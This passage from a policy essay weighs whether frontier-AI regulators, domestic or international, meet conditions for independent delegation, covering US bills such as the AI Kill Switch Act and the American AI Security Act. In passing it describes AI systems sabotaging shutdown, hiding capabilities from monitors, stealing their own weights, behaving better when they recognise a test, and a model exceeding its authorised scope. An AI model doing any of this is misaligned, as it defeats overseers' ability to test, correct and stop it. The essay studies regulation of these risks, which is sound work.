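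Sunstein sees a good argument in principle for making the commission independent, to reduce political pressure, but thinks Congress probably lacks the power to do so. He suggests that a president might publicly promise not to dismiss members without cause. No court could enforce this promise, so it would work only if breaking it would hurt the president politically.

His commission would also fit Tucker's other conditions badly if it were fully independent. Sunstein suggests it might have to weigh costs against benefits when writing rules, which would leave unelected members to decide how much risk to accept. Presidential control would at least give voters someone to hold responsible for that choice.

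### The democratic case for political control

Roberts defended the ruling on democratic grounds, writing that when officials use power badly, people should know "whom to blame" and whom to fire. He added that independent agencies do not escape politics, because an agency that no longer answers to the president tends to defer to Congress instead. By this reasoning, Lutnick's order was more democratic than the same order would have been from a five-member commission, because everyone knew the administration was responsible.

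The argument is especially strong for frontier AI because stopping a leading model can affect national security, foreign relations and hundreds of millions of users. In Maskin and Tirole's model, elected officials should make the most important decisions. Political control also makes it easier to correct a mistake. The June order, for example, lasted less than three weeks. If an independent commission had made the same decision, companies and voters might have had to wait for a court to overturn it.

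But blame works only if voters have the facts. In June they knew who gave the order but could not see the evidence for it, so they had little basis for judging whether Lutnick was careful, hostile to Anthropic or both. Elections are also a blunt check. A voter who disliked the order would have to weigh it against everything else the administration had done, and the Constitution bars Trump from being elected again, so voters could punish only his party. In *The What, When, How, and Why of Presidential Regulation*, a review of Meyer and Sitaraman's article, Murphy (2025) worries about a president's power to decide which domestic groups to favour.

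Political control therefore needs the same openness that Tucker demands of independent agencies. A president could remain in charge of an AI regulator that had to publish its standards, apply them to every developer and explain each exception. These rules would make a decision to abandon a safety limit visible, though they would not stop a determined president from making it.

### Would independence last?

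A legislature can protect a regulator, but a later one can remove the protection. The British Parliament, for example, could create an independent AI regulator by ordinary statute and abolish it the same way. In their 2023 article *Reversing delegation?*, the political scientists Mark Thatcher, Alec Stone Sweet and Bernardo Rangoni distinguish political attacks on unelected bodies from decisions to take back their powers. Politicians may attack an agency for years without taking back its powers, perhaps because repeal takes effort or because the agency is a convenient target for blame.

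Reversals do happen. In 1832 President Andrew Jackson vetoed a bill to renew the charter of the Second Bank of the United States, which private shareholders largely controlled. He then won re-election, and the country went about 80 years without a central bank. In *Slaughter*, by contrast, judges removed a protection that Congress had not repealed.

Independence can therefore make a promise harder to break, but it cannot preserve one that the public no longer supports. An AI regulator would be vulnerable at first because it would have few loyal supporters, while the companies it restrained would already have money and access to politicians. If it blocked a popular model in its first year, it could lose its independence the following year.

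Frontier AI meets Tucker's commitment condition only for enforcing a risk limit that elected politicians have already set. Politicians will be tempted to make exceptions once a valuable model is ready, and developers who expect exceptions will invest less in safety. The condition does not justify letting unelected officials choose the limit, because politicians do not break a promise when they change it to match how much risk the public will accept. In the United States, Congress can write the limit into law, but after *Slaughter* it cannot protect the leaders who enforce it from a president who wants an exception.

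## Would a mandate limited to a few catastrophic capabilities meet the conditions?

Some legislators would have the regulator look for a few named capabilities instead of overseeing every risk from frontier AI. These might include help with biological or chemical weapons, severe cyberattacks or escape from human control. Voters who disagree about the rest of AI policy probably agree that a chatbot should not help anyone make nerve gas, and a rule against such help would harm few honest users.

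In December 2024 a bipartisan group of five senators proposed this kind of limited mandate for a review office in the Commerce Department, which would deal only with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Maggie Hassan's office. The bill, which never passed, would have banned the release of risky models, according to *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. In May 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged the Trump administration to screen models for cyberattack and weapons capabilities and to deny government contracts to companies that failed the screening, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

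### The American AI Security Act

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the most developed version of such a mandate on 10 November 2026. Gottheimer had complained in *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) that the "purely voluntary nature" of President Trump's June order "lacks real teeth". Under the bill, the Commerce Department would write the rules. Before releasing a covered model, developers would have to give access to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks. MeriTalk reports that they would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and release plans, and go through another review after any substantial modification. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make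 a chemical, biological or radiological weapon.

Each review would last 30 days and could be extended once, by 30 days. A developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

Suppose the NSA has enough specialists to review three models at a time, at 30 days each, or about 36 a year. If developers submitted 60 new or modified models in a year, that default could let about 24 reach the public without a finished review. Congress could instead ban release until the NSA had finished, but then the NSA could block a model indefinitely by doing nothing.

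The default also lets politicians quietly break a safety promise. A president who wanted fewer delays could leave the review team short of staff, and models would come out without anyone having to approve them. Congress could make this harder by requiring the NSA to report the number of missed deadlines, which legislators could easily check.

Gottheimer argues that outside testing groups lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. He may be right, but Tucker wants experts outside an agency who can contradict it. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the June order already told officials, including the NSA's director, to develop a classified process for assessing models. If the NSA required changes because of a classified test, Congress's intelligence committees might be able to judge its decision, but voters could not.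 The NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems, so it may have its own uses for a model that is good at hacking.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the government intervene later, after something had gone wrong. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to do so after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred.

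In the text that Lieu's office published, U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a covered incident is any of four things, as long as it happens outside structured testing:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
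- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs.

Most of this list is narrow, but the definition of a loss-of-control scenario covers any goal that the developer or operator did not intend. A model stealing its own weights, the numbers that make it up, is only one example. An airline's AI booking agent that began giving away refunds to please customers could arguably qualify.

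The Secretary would have broad power. An emergency order would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, but it could require a complete shutdown, and the text sets no end date, whereas an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act lasts at most 90 days without a new finding. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and the request would count as refused if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The company could then go to a federal appeals court. Congress would receive a report but would not get a vote. The Secretary would also update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, so the mandate could grow without new legislation.

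The Kill Switch Act would do little about weapons before an attack. If a model helped someone make a toxin, the Secretary would normally have to wait until ten people had died before acting. The two bills would therefore work better together than either alone.

Anthropic has proposed a narrow mandate that limits both when and how the government could block a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays a Politico report that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on about the scale that the FRONTIER Act calls catastrophic. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model, and no other agency could halt it, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly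 pitches draft bill*.

Anthropic has an interest in these limits, which would probably have prevented the June order that took its models offline. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft does give the final decision to a judge, whom a president cannot dismiss. Congress can no longer give the head of a regulator that protection. But the judge could act only when the Commerce Department asked, so the draft would protect developers from a reckless government better than it would protect the public from a lax one.

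### Help with biological and chemical weapons

Congress could state such a limited mandate fairly clearly: "No developer may release a model that gives an untrained person substantially more help with a mass-casualty weapon than they could get without AI." Officials would still have to interpret "substantially", but they would not have to weigh the danger against medical research or competition with China. Public preferences on this question are probably as settled as on any in AI policy.

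Few users would lose from the rule. A filter that refuses questions about pathogens would annoy some vaccine researchers, but their employers could arrange special access. Developers of open-weight models would lose much more, since anyone who downloads a model can remove its filters. If a model were dangerous without them, the rule would in effect ban its open release.

Success is harder to check, because nobody can ethically ask volunteers to build a real weapon. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic (2026) judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both judgments may be right, but whether a model crosses such a threshold depends heavily on whose abilities and which weapons the threshold describes. A regulator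 could more easily check whether the filters withstand attack.

The commitment problem is weak as long as filters work, because hardly any customers want weapons recipes and politicians have little reason to allow them. It becomes serious only if the filters fail and the government has to hold back the whole model. Help with making these weapons comes closest to meeting the conditions, at least for models that developers keep on their own servers.

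### Severe cyberattacks

Testers can measure cyber capability best. They can set up a simulated network, see whether a model breaks in, and repeat the test with next year's model. OpenAI's decisions in 2026 suggest that developers can notice when a model crosses a cyber threshold. In February the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cyber capability as a precaution (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*), and in September it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level (*Path to Astra*).

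OpenAI still had to decide what to do with the model after it crossed the threshold. Within days, it began releasing a version of Astra that refuses advanced cyber requests, and it limited the full capabilities to a small group. Anthropic had similarly kept Mythos 5 for selected organisations. Such a group might include a large bank but leave out a rural hospital that attackers are just as likely to target. A regulator that chose the group would be deciding who gets the best defences.

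Congress could reduce regulators' discretion over access by fixing an order of priority, such as putting operators of power grids and hospitals first, but officials would still have to judge which applicants were trustworthy. Politicians would also be tempted to make exceptions, since the armed forces want these capabilities and companies earn money from them. The testing meets the conditions fairly well, but elected officials should decide who gets access.

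### Escape from human control

Customers don't buy models for their ability to resist being switched off, so preventing that resistance has fewer conflicts with civilian use than cyber defence does. Large majorities of both parties told the AI Policy Institute they wanted a guaranteed off switch. Congress could write a clear rule by naming particular acts, such as disabling a monitor or copying model weights without permission. The Kill Switch Act's catch-all definition would leave officials to decide which unintended goals matter.

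Checking compliance is the main difficulty, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it. A developer can still learn from a failed test and act on it. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. But no public standard defines what result would have been good enough.

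The regulator also lacks reliable tools. The directors of Britain's AI Security Institute doubt that current techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. If they are right, the regulator could only stop such a model, and the delay would hurt users and developers. An independent agency could investigate escapes and order repairs, but it should not yet decide alone which models are controllable enough to release.

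The marks below assume that the mandate covers only the capability in question.

| Condition | Biological and chemical weapons | Severe cyberattacks | Escape from control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear goal | Yes, if Congress defines how much help is too much | Partly, because defenders need the same skills | Partly, if Congress names the acts |
| Checkable results | Partly | Partly: capability yes, prevention no | No |
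| Settled preferences | Probably | Partly | On the aim, not the cost |
| Tools that work | Mostly, except for open-weight models | Partly | No |
| No big choices about who gains and loses | Mostly met | Not met | Not met if delay is the only tool |
| Commitment problem | Weak while filters work | Strong | Strong |
| **Overall** | **Close to qualifying** | **Testing qualifies, access decisions do not** | **Does not yet qualify** |

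The marks suggest that politicians are most tempted to break a promise to withhold a capability when it is valuable, which is also when the most people lose from withholding it. A narrow mandate works best for help with weapons partly because regulators there least need insulation from politicians.

### What the list leaves out

The proposals do not agree on which capabilities are catastrophic.

| Proposal | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Escape from control |
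|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Senate bill | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Yes | No |
| American AI Security Act | Chemical, biological, radiological | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's draft | Biological | Yes | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | After 10 deaths or $100 million of damage | After the same harm | Yes |

Deciding which capabilities to list means judging which harms deserve a regulator. Tucker would have legislators make that judgment, so the list is legitimate if they choose it openly. It is less legitimate if it only reflects what an intelligence agency already knows how to assess or what a developer will accept.

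Gottheimer and Lawler address escaping agents in a separate bill. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Josh Gottheimer's office, presents it as a way for businesses and federal agencies to see dangerous agents on their own networks and stop them. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill would direct the government's standards body to write security standards. Neither bill would require the government to review whether a new model is likely to escape.

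A short list also misses dangers that do not resemble weapons, such as large-scale manipulation of voters. Some legislators worry most about AI that speeds up AI research. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would treat the ability to do this as one sign of the superintelligence it bans, according to Crowell & Moring. A model could greatly speed up AI research and still pass an NSA review for weapons and cyber capabilities.

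These gaps matter less if other laws can fill them. Anthropic's draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. A state might then be unable to require developers to disclose a risk missing from the federal list. A narrow federal mandate is much easier to defend if states can keep their own rules.

A list of catastrophic capabilities also becomes outdated. The senators who wrote the 2024 bill left out escape from control, and less than two years later the Hugging Face break-in made it one of the main reasons for new legislation. Once an agency has full access to every leading model, politicians will also find other things for it to look for. A president might ask it to search for political bias, and a worried Congress might add fraud or job losses.

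The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States shows how far a security mandate can stretch. In 1988 Congress let the president, after a review by this committee of officials, block foreign takeovers that threatened national security. By 2019 the committee had pressed a Chinese company to sell the dating app Grindr, apparently because foreign spies could misuse its users' personal data. That concern was reasonable, but few of the legislators who voted in 1988 could have imagined it. Congress had widened the committee's powers in 2018, so voters could at least see part of the expansion.

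### Who should revise the list?

Congress already lets officials revise a list of dangerous germs and toxins whose users must register with the government. A 2002 law requires the health secretary to review the list at least every two years and to consider factors such as how contagious a germ is and whether treatments exist. Scientists can argue about whether a germ meets those criteria. There is no equivalent agreement on what makes an AI capability catastrophic, so a regulator with the same freedom could choose part of its own goal.

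Congress could keep the list in the statute and let the regulator propose changes. If a danger were urgent, the regulator could add a capability for 180 days, after which the addition would lapse unless Congress approved it. During that time, the regulator could demand tests and information but could not block a model solely because of the added capability. Removing a capability would also require a vote of Congress, so that companies could not get one dropped by quietly lobbying officials.

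The annual defence authorisation act would be a practical place for these votes. Congress has passed one every year for more than sixty years, even when it could agree on little else. Legislators could use it each year to renew, add or remove capabilities, and the NSA or whichever body ran the tests would have to explain beforehand which capabilities still posed a serious danger. These bills are long and often include unrelated amendments, so few voters would follow the debate, but anyone could find out how their representatives had voted.

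## Do the conditions hold for an international AI body?

Even a list of dangerous capabilities that Congress revised every year would bind only the developers that American law can reach. A company in Shenzhen or Paris could build what an American company may not, and each government could cite looser rules abroad as a reason to relax its own. Some people therefore want an international body to set limits on frontier AI, or to check that countries follow them. Such a body would be further from voters than a domestic regulator, which makes Tucker's conditions harder to meet.

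### Why states delegate, and whom the agent answers to

Political scientists apply the same principal-agent theory to international organisations that economists apply to domestic agencies. Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, in *Delegation under anarchy* (2006), define delegation as a conditional grant of authority that the principal can take back. States are more likely to delegate when the benefits are large, for example when an organisation can pool scarce expertise, settle disputes, or make promises more believable by checking that they are kept. States are less likely to delegate when they want different things, or when an organisation's voting rules do not match its members' real power.

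Agency slack takes two main forms, shirking and slippage. An AI inspectorate would be shirking if it avoided difficult inspections, and slippage would occur if it used a mandate on weapons to campaign about job losses. Hawkins and colleagues also separate discretion from autonomy. A commander who orders a lieutenant to take a hill but leaves the tactics open gives the lieutenant discretion, which is close to instrument independence. Autonomy is the room for independent action that remains after the principal has set up its controls, so a closely watched agent can have wide discretion and little autonomy.

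Much depends on who counts as the principal. Tierney (2008), in *Delegation Success and Policy Failure*, distinguishes a single principal from multiple and collective ones. An American agency has multiple principals, because Congress and the president can each reward or punish it without the other's consent. Most international organisations have a collective principal, because the member states must decide together before they can give the staff an order. Tierney borrows an example from David Lake, a liberal Democrat in a heavily Republican district. Lake dislikes how his congressman votes but cannot call it shirking when the congressman follows most of his neighbours.

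The voting rule determines how easily the members can redirect the staff.

| Body | Who must agree to a new instruction | Can the United States block it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | 9 of 15 members, with no veto from the five permanent ones | Yes |
| NATO's council | Every member | Yes |
| World Bank's board | A majority of shares, which as few as 8 countries could hold | No, except on changes to the basic rules |
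| World Health Organization's assembly | A majority of countries | No |

The Security Council veto protected the independence of UN weapons inspectors in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq refused to admit American troops and the United States refused a permanent ceasefire without inspections, so both accepted UN inspectors. The Security Council created an inspection body, UNSCOM, and let it choose which sites to visit. UNSCOM set up its own intelligence unit over American objections, and later a unit to hunt for concealed weapons over Russian ones. Neither country could stop it, because new orders needed the consent of all five permanent members.

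In the months before the 2003 invasion, the United States wanted the inspectors' successors to report that Iraq was in breach, but Tierney finds that it could do very little to influence them. Hawkins and colleagues, including Tierney, had earlier cited the same inspectors as agents with little autonomy, because Washington pressed them constantly. Tierney's later, more detailed account suggests that a government without enough votes can press hard and still fail.

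### From the voter to the secretariat

Suppose a Danish voter wants an international AI body to be stricter. She probably chooses a party for its policy on taxes or health care, so parliament can infer little about her views on AI from her vote. Parliament can accept or reject the treaty that creates the body, but it can hardly amend a text that other countries have already agreed to. The government then instructs, often in private, its delegate to the governing board, and members of parliament may learn only later that the delegate voted for weak inspections. On the board, Denmark is one country among many, and the majority may include unelected governments. The secretariat, the body's permanent staff, knows more about the models than the delegates do and decides what goes into its reports.

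That chain has four links, compared with two between a voter and a domestic regulator. As an illustration, if each link followed the wishes of the one before it 90% of the time, all four would do so 66% of the time and the two domestic ones 81% of the time. The board differs from the other links because Denmark can lose a vote there without anyone disobeying it, and its voters still do not get what they wanted. A national parliament can repeal a law that created a regulator, but Denmark alone could only leave the international body.

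Hawkins and colleagues argue that states do not find international organisations inherently harder to control than domestic agencies. Even if that is right, it concerns control by governments, not by voters. A secretariat could obey its board while the board ignored what most voters in the member countries wanted.

The democratic theorist Robert Dahl doubted in 1999 that international organisations could be democratic. He argued that voters have little control over foreign policy even in well-established democracies, because the issues are remote and complicated, so they would have even less control over a body in which foreign governments also make decisions. He described these organisations as systems of bargaining among officials and political leaders. Countries might still gain by joining them, but Dahl wanted citizens to count the loss of democratic control as a disadvantage.

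Andrew Moravcsik, a political scientist who studies the European Union, replied that critics should compare international organisations with real democracies, which already leave many decisions to judges and central bankers. He pointed out that most organisations have small budgets, few staff and narrow powers, and that governments watch them closely. His argument works well for a panel that writes reports, but less well for a body that could forbid a company to train a model, since few international organisations have held so much power over private firms.

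A better reply for frontier AI is that the Danish voter already has no control over decisions made in Washington or Beijing, such as the June order that took two models offline worldwide. An international board would give her government a small say, but American voters would lose some of theirs.

### How states regain control

The World Bank is a well-studied case of states trying to correct an agent. In the 1980s the bank financed roads and dams that destroyed forests and displaced people. Environmental groups lobbied the US Congress, which threatened the bank's funding, and member states gradually changed how the bank worked. It expanded its environmental staff, began to assess projects' environmental effects in advance and, in 1993, created a panel to hear complaints from people harmed by its projects.

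Nielson and Tierney (2003), in *Delegation to International Organizations*, compared these reforms with the bank's lending from 1980 to 2000 to explain why the bank had drifted from its members' wishes and how the members had brought it back. They conclude that states can rein in an organisation by changing whom it hires, how they monitor it and what procedures it must follow. Complaints from individual governments achieve much less, because the staff answer to the members collectively.

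In *World Bank Environmental Reform*, Gutner (2005), who also favours principal-agent theory, questioned how new the model was and criticised the methods and data. Nielson and Tierney (2005) defended both in *Theory, Data, and Hypothesis Testing*. Such studies are difficult because lending can change when borrowers want different projects, even if no government has disciplined the bank. States took about a decade to correct the bank, and an AI inspectorate that drifted for that long would miss many generations of models.

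States acted much faster against the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical plants and checks that countries destroy their chemical weapons. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became its first director-general in 1997. Mother Jones (2002) reports that all the member states, including the United States, re-elected him in 2000, and that in February 2001 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, wrote to praise his work. By March 2002 the United States was leading a motion of no confidence against him, accusing him of mismanagement. Bustani believed he was targeted for being too independent, and his supporters pointed to his efforts to bring Iraq into the organisation, which could have complicated the case for war.

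He survived that motion but lost a vote on his dismissal on 22 April. The Sun Journal reports that 48 countries voted to remove him, 7 voted against and 43 abstained. Removal required two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions, so the motion passed with 87% of those votes but the support of only a third of the organisation's 145 members. The United States paid 22% of the budget and had hinted that it would withhold its dues if Bustani stayed. According to the Arms Control Association, this led to speculation that some countries backed the motion to protect the organisation's funding. The conference chairman then thanked Bustani for making the OPCW one of the foremost disarmament organisations (OPCW 2002).

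Bustani appealed to the ILO Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes for many international organisations. Its *Judgment No. 2232* (2003) set aside the dismissal and awarded him compensation, but by then another director-general had replaced him. *Casenote*, a legal commentary, observes that the head of such an organisation is more than an ordinary employee, which makes it unusual for judges to review a decision by all its member states.

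The United States could not redirect the inspectors in Iraq, but it could have the head of the OPCW removed. The voting rules explain much of the difference. Other countries could veto new orders in the Security Council, while in the OPCW the United States needed only the support of enough other members and a large share of the budget. A director-general who expects to be removed this way has a reason to avoid offending the largest contributor. The head of an AI inspectorate would have the same reason if its main contributors were also home to the main AI developers.

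More job security would help with that but could cause another problem. *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?* (Heldt, Mello and colleagues, 2022) compares sixteen UN institutions and finds two combinations of features that go with slack. Both include staffing rules that favour the organisation. One adds wide access for outside groups, and the other adds extensive authority and a vague mandate. The evidence is indirect, because Heldt and colleagues infer slack from how states respond, for example by cutting a budget, and states sometimes cut budgets for other reasons. Still, a body with secure staff, broad powers and an instruction to "make AI safe" would match the second combination.

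Oversight also suffers when several principals can each leave it to the others. Gailmard, in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, models legislators who all learn the results when one of them pays for an audit. Suppose an audit of an AI body costs $10 million and is worth $3 million to each of five governments. Together they would gain $15 million from it, but none would pay for it alone. Graham, in *International organizations as collective agents*, studied the World Health Organization's work on health systems from 1982 to 2008 and found that fragmentation inside the organisation also made states' controls less effective.

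### Bureaucracies with authority of their own

Barnett and Finnemore argue in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999) that international officials have influence no state granted them. Principal-agent theory overlooks this influence because it treats an international body's power as delegated by states. People defer to bureaucracies because bureaucracies appear impartial and expert and follow general rules. The influence this gives officials includes the power to define the categories everyone else uses. For example, UN officials helped decide who counts as a refugee and what counts as development, and governments then made policy in those terms.

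The habits that make a bureaucracy credible can also make it fail. Its staff may care more about following rules than about their purpose, and states may not close it down when this happens. Barnett and Finnemore call such failures pathologies. They also object that principal-agent theory has to assume in advance what an organisation's staff want, even though the organisation's culture shapes those wants. Their later book, *Rules for the World* (2004), concludes that international organisations' authority lets them expand in ways their creators did not intend.

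For AI, this would begin with definitions. A body that only published reports might still settle what counts as a "dangerous capability" or an "adequate safeguard", and national regulators, courts and insurers could adopt its definitions without a vote in any legislature. It might also keep certifying models by a test they had learned to recognise, because the test was the official one. The two theories imply different remedies. If the problem is slack, states need better monitoring and a credible threat to cut funds. If the problem is deference, they need rival experts who can challenge the body's definitions, as Tucker would want for a domestic agency.

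### Proposals and existing arrangements

In 2023, OpenAI's leaders proposed that a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) should eventually inspect the most capable systems, require audits and restrict their deployment. The same year, Robert Trager, a political scientist, and several colleagues proposed that an international organisation certify countries instead of companies. Each country would regulate its own developers, the organisation would check whether the country's rules met a minimum standard, and members would refuse certain trade with countries that failed. Their scheme preserves more of voters' influence, because a national regulator would still deal with each company. A UN advisory body considered an international agency in 2024 but did not recommend creating one yet.

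Existing international arrangements are much weaker. The UN's scientific panel on AI has forty experts who serve in a personal capacity and write assessments that must not prescribe policy. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States against. In 2024, ten members, including Britain, the United States and the EU, formed a network of their national AI institutes that compares testing methods and runs joint exercises. China does not belong to it, and in late 2025 the network dropped the word "safety" from its name. In September 2026, according to Axios, the United States and China agreed to a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Beijing's statement used a plainer name for the dialogue.

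None of the three can inspect a company or give it an order. Because they have so little power, Tucker's conditions hardly apply to them. The panel can mislead people or be ignored, but governments still make all the decisions.

### Advice, verification and rules

Inspectors would have a harder job with AI than with nuclear material. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and its inspectors can weigh what a country declares. No comparable physical measure shows when an AI model becomes dangerous. Inspectors could count advanced chips and check how much computing a training run uses, but the EU's experience suggests that any computing threshold will soon be out of date. Inspectors could also miss a hidden data centre, just as nuclear inspectors can miss a hidden plant.

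The commitment problem is stronger between countries than within one. Suppose the United States and China would each gain $300 billion if both held back dangerous models, and nothing if both raced. A country that raced secretly while the other held back would gain $500 billion, or nothing if it were caught, because the other would resume racing. Cheating would then have the higher expected gain only if the chance of getting caught were below 40%. Inspectors who caught half of all violations would be enough to sustain the agreement, but without inspectors each country would expect the other to cheat. This calculation fails if a single successful violation gives the cheater an irreversible lead.

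Verification worked in Iraq. After the invasion, the American-led survey group spent more in one year than the UN's inspectors had in twelve and found no banned weapons, so Tierney concludes that the inspectors had been highly effective. Verification did not prevent the war, because the inspectors could report facts but could not make the United States act on them. Inspections also carried a risk of spying, which AI companies would take seriously. Credible evidence emerged in 1998 and 1999 that American intelligence officers had joined the inspection teams and planted listening devices. An inspector inside an AI company could steal the weights of a model worth billions of dollars, and both Washington and Beijing would remember the spying in Iraq.

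The marks below rate each task as an international body would carry it out.

| Condition | Advice | Verification | Rules and licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear goal | Yes | Yes, if a treaty names the limits | No |
| Checkable results | Partly, since other scientists can review reports | Partly: declared sites yes, hidden ones no | No |
| Settled preferences | Mostly | Not yet | No |
| Tools that work | Yes | Partly | Partly |
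| No big choices about who gains and loses | Mostly met | Mostly met once a treaty sets the limits | Not met |
| Commitment problem | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Legislators can oversee it | Easily enough, because it decides nothing | Weakly | Weakly |
| **Overall** | **Qualifies, with little need for insulation** | **Could qualify** | **Does not qualify** |

Licensing most clearly fails the condition on distribution. A body that decided which models anyone may train would also decide which countries may have an AI industry. The Non-Proliferation Treaty made a similar choice by letting five countries keep nuclear weapons while the other members agreed not to have them. But governments negotiated that treaty and national parliaments ratified it. An AI body with a general power to grant licences would make such choices itself, for a technology that also has enormous civilian uses.

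Preferences are also less settled across countries than within the United States, where voters at least agree on the aim. The Trump administration opposed even the scientific panel. To join a verification treaty, the United States would need a president willing to sign it and 67 votes in the Senate, which would require support from both parties.

A verification body comes closest to justifying real delegation, provided that governments set the limits in a treaty and inspectors judge only whether countries comply. The Iraqi case suggests that members should agree on the inspectors' powers at the start, because a member with a veto could then block later attempts to weaken them. The same veto would make the limits hard to update. A single government could keep an obsolete threshold in force if the treaty never expired, or end the inspections if the treaty needed unanimous renewal every few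 years.

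## What can make up for conditions that are not met?

If a regulator fails one of Tucker's conditions, a legislature can keep the decision, or delegate it anyway and add a safeguard. Some safeguards return the decision to elected officials, which restores consent, but most only help unelected officials decide better.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses the case of social media to argue that good decisions do not make up for a lack of consent. Meta created an Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on what users may post and publishes its reasons. Abiri accepts that such procedures can make decisions less arbitrary, but argues that they don't explain why a company should have this power over public debate. He concludes that "procedural polish cannot substitute for public authorship". Abiri is asking whether people believe that power is rightful, while Tucker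 asks whether they have good reason to accept it, but the argument applies to both questions.

### Closer court review

Tucker would have judges review agencies more strictly when they fall short of his principles. Stricter review would protect a developer from an official with a grudge, but it would do much less for consent. If a judge had to decide whether a patient's wait for a better medicine outweighed a stranger's safety, an unelected person would still be making the choice.

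Judges are better at enforcing limits that a legislature has already set. The FRONTIER Act, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, would make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask a court to block an order that skipped the procedure. This rule might have covered the June order against Anthropic, although the government could have cited a different reason.

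Court review also favours developers, who can sue when the government stops their model, while citizens who think the government is too lenient usually cannot. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row wanted the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs not approved for lethal injections. The Supreme Court held that judges should normally not review an agency's refusal to act. *Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State* (Cohen, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) adds that extra rounds of review help parties with money and can delay a decision for years. Stricter review alone would therefore tend to make an AI regulator more cautious about confronting companies.

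### Making legislators vote

Sunset dates are most useful when public preferences are unsettled. In 2008 Congress let intelligence agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies without a warrant for each target, but only for a few years. It renewed the power in 2012, 2018 and 2024. In 2024 the deadline led the House to vote on whether officials should need a warrant to search those messages for Americans' communications. The proposal failed on a 212 to 212 tie, but voters could see where their representatives stood on a fairly specific question.

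A sunset date achieves little if nothing happens when it passes. The authorisation for the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, expired in 2013, but Congress kept funding the agency for more than a decade.

Congress can also override a regulator. The Congressional Review Act gives it a fast procedure for cancelling rules, which it used once in the act's first twenty years and then 16 times in 2017 and 2018, after a change of president. A president will usually veto an attempt to cancel his own officials' rules, so the procedure works mainly against the previous administration's rules. It also doesn't cover an order against one company, such as the suspension of a single model.

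How much control Congress has over a delegated power depends heavily on what happens if it does nothing. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the national emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, but he vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued. Congress could reverse that default for AI. Under the FRONTIER Act's time limits, one provisional order and one final order could stop a model for at most 135 days. If any renewal lapsed unless Congress approved it, elected politicians would have to decide on the suspensions that burden users most. However, a deadlocked Congress could then let an unsafe model back into use.

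### Reasons, dissents and inside information

Published reasons let voters and outside experts check a decision they did not make. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would have to publish every final order, with sensitive details removed, but would not have to publish provisional orders. An order as short as June's 18-day shutdown could remain provisional until it was lifted. The government would then have to publish its reasons for lifting it but not for imposing it. The Secretary would also have to support a final order with a technical assessment, but only if the department has published relevant methods, so the Secretary could avoid this duty by publishing none.

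Dissents are especially useful when experts disagree about a rare disaster. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the official inquiry, insisted on writing his own appendix. He reported that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The fleet eventually lost 2 shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. If NASA had published both estimates, Congress could have asked about the difference before the accident. The FRONTIER Act gives its rule-making powers to a single Under Secretary, who would have no colleague to dissent, whereas members of Sunstein's five-member commission could dissent from one another.

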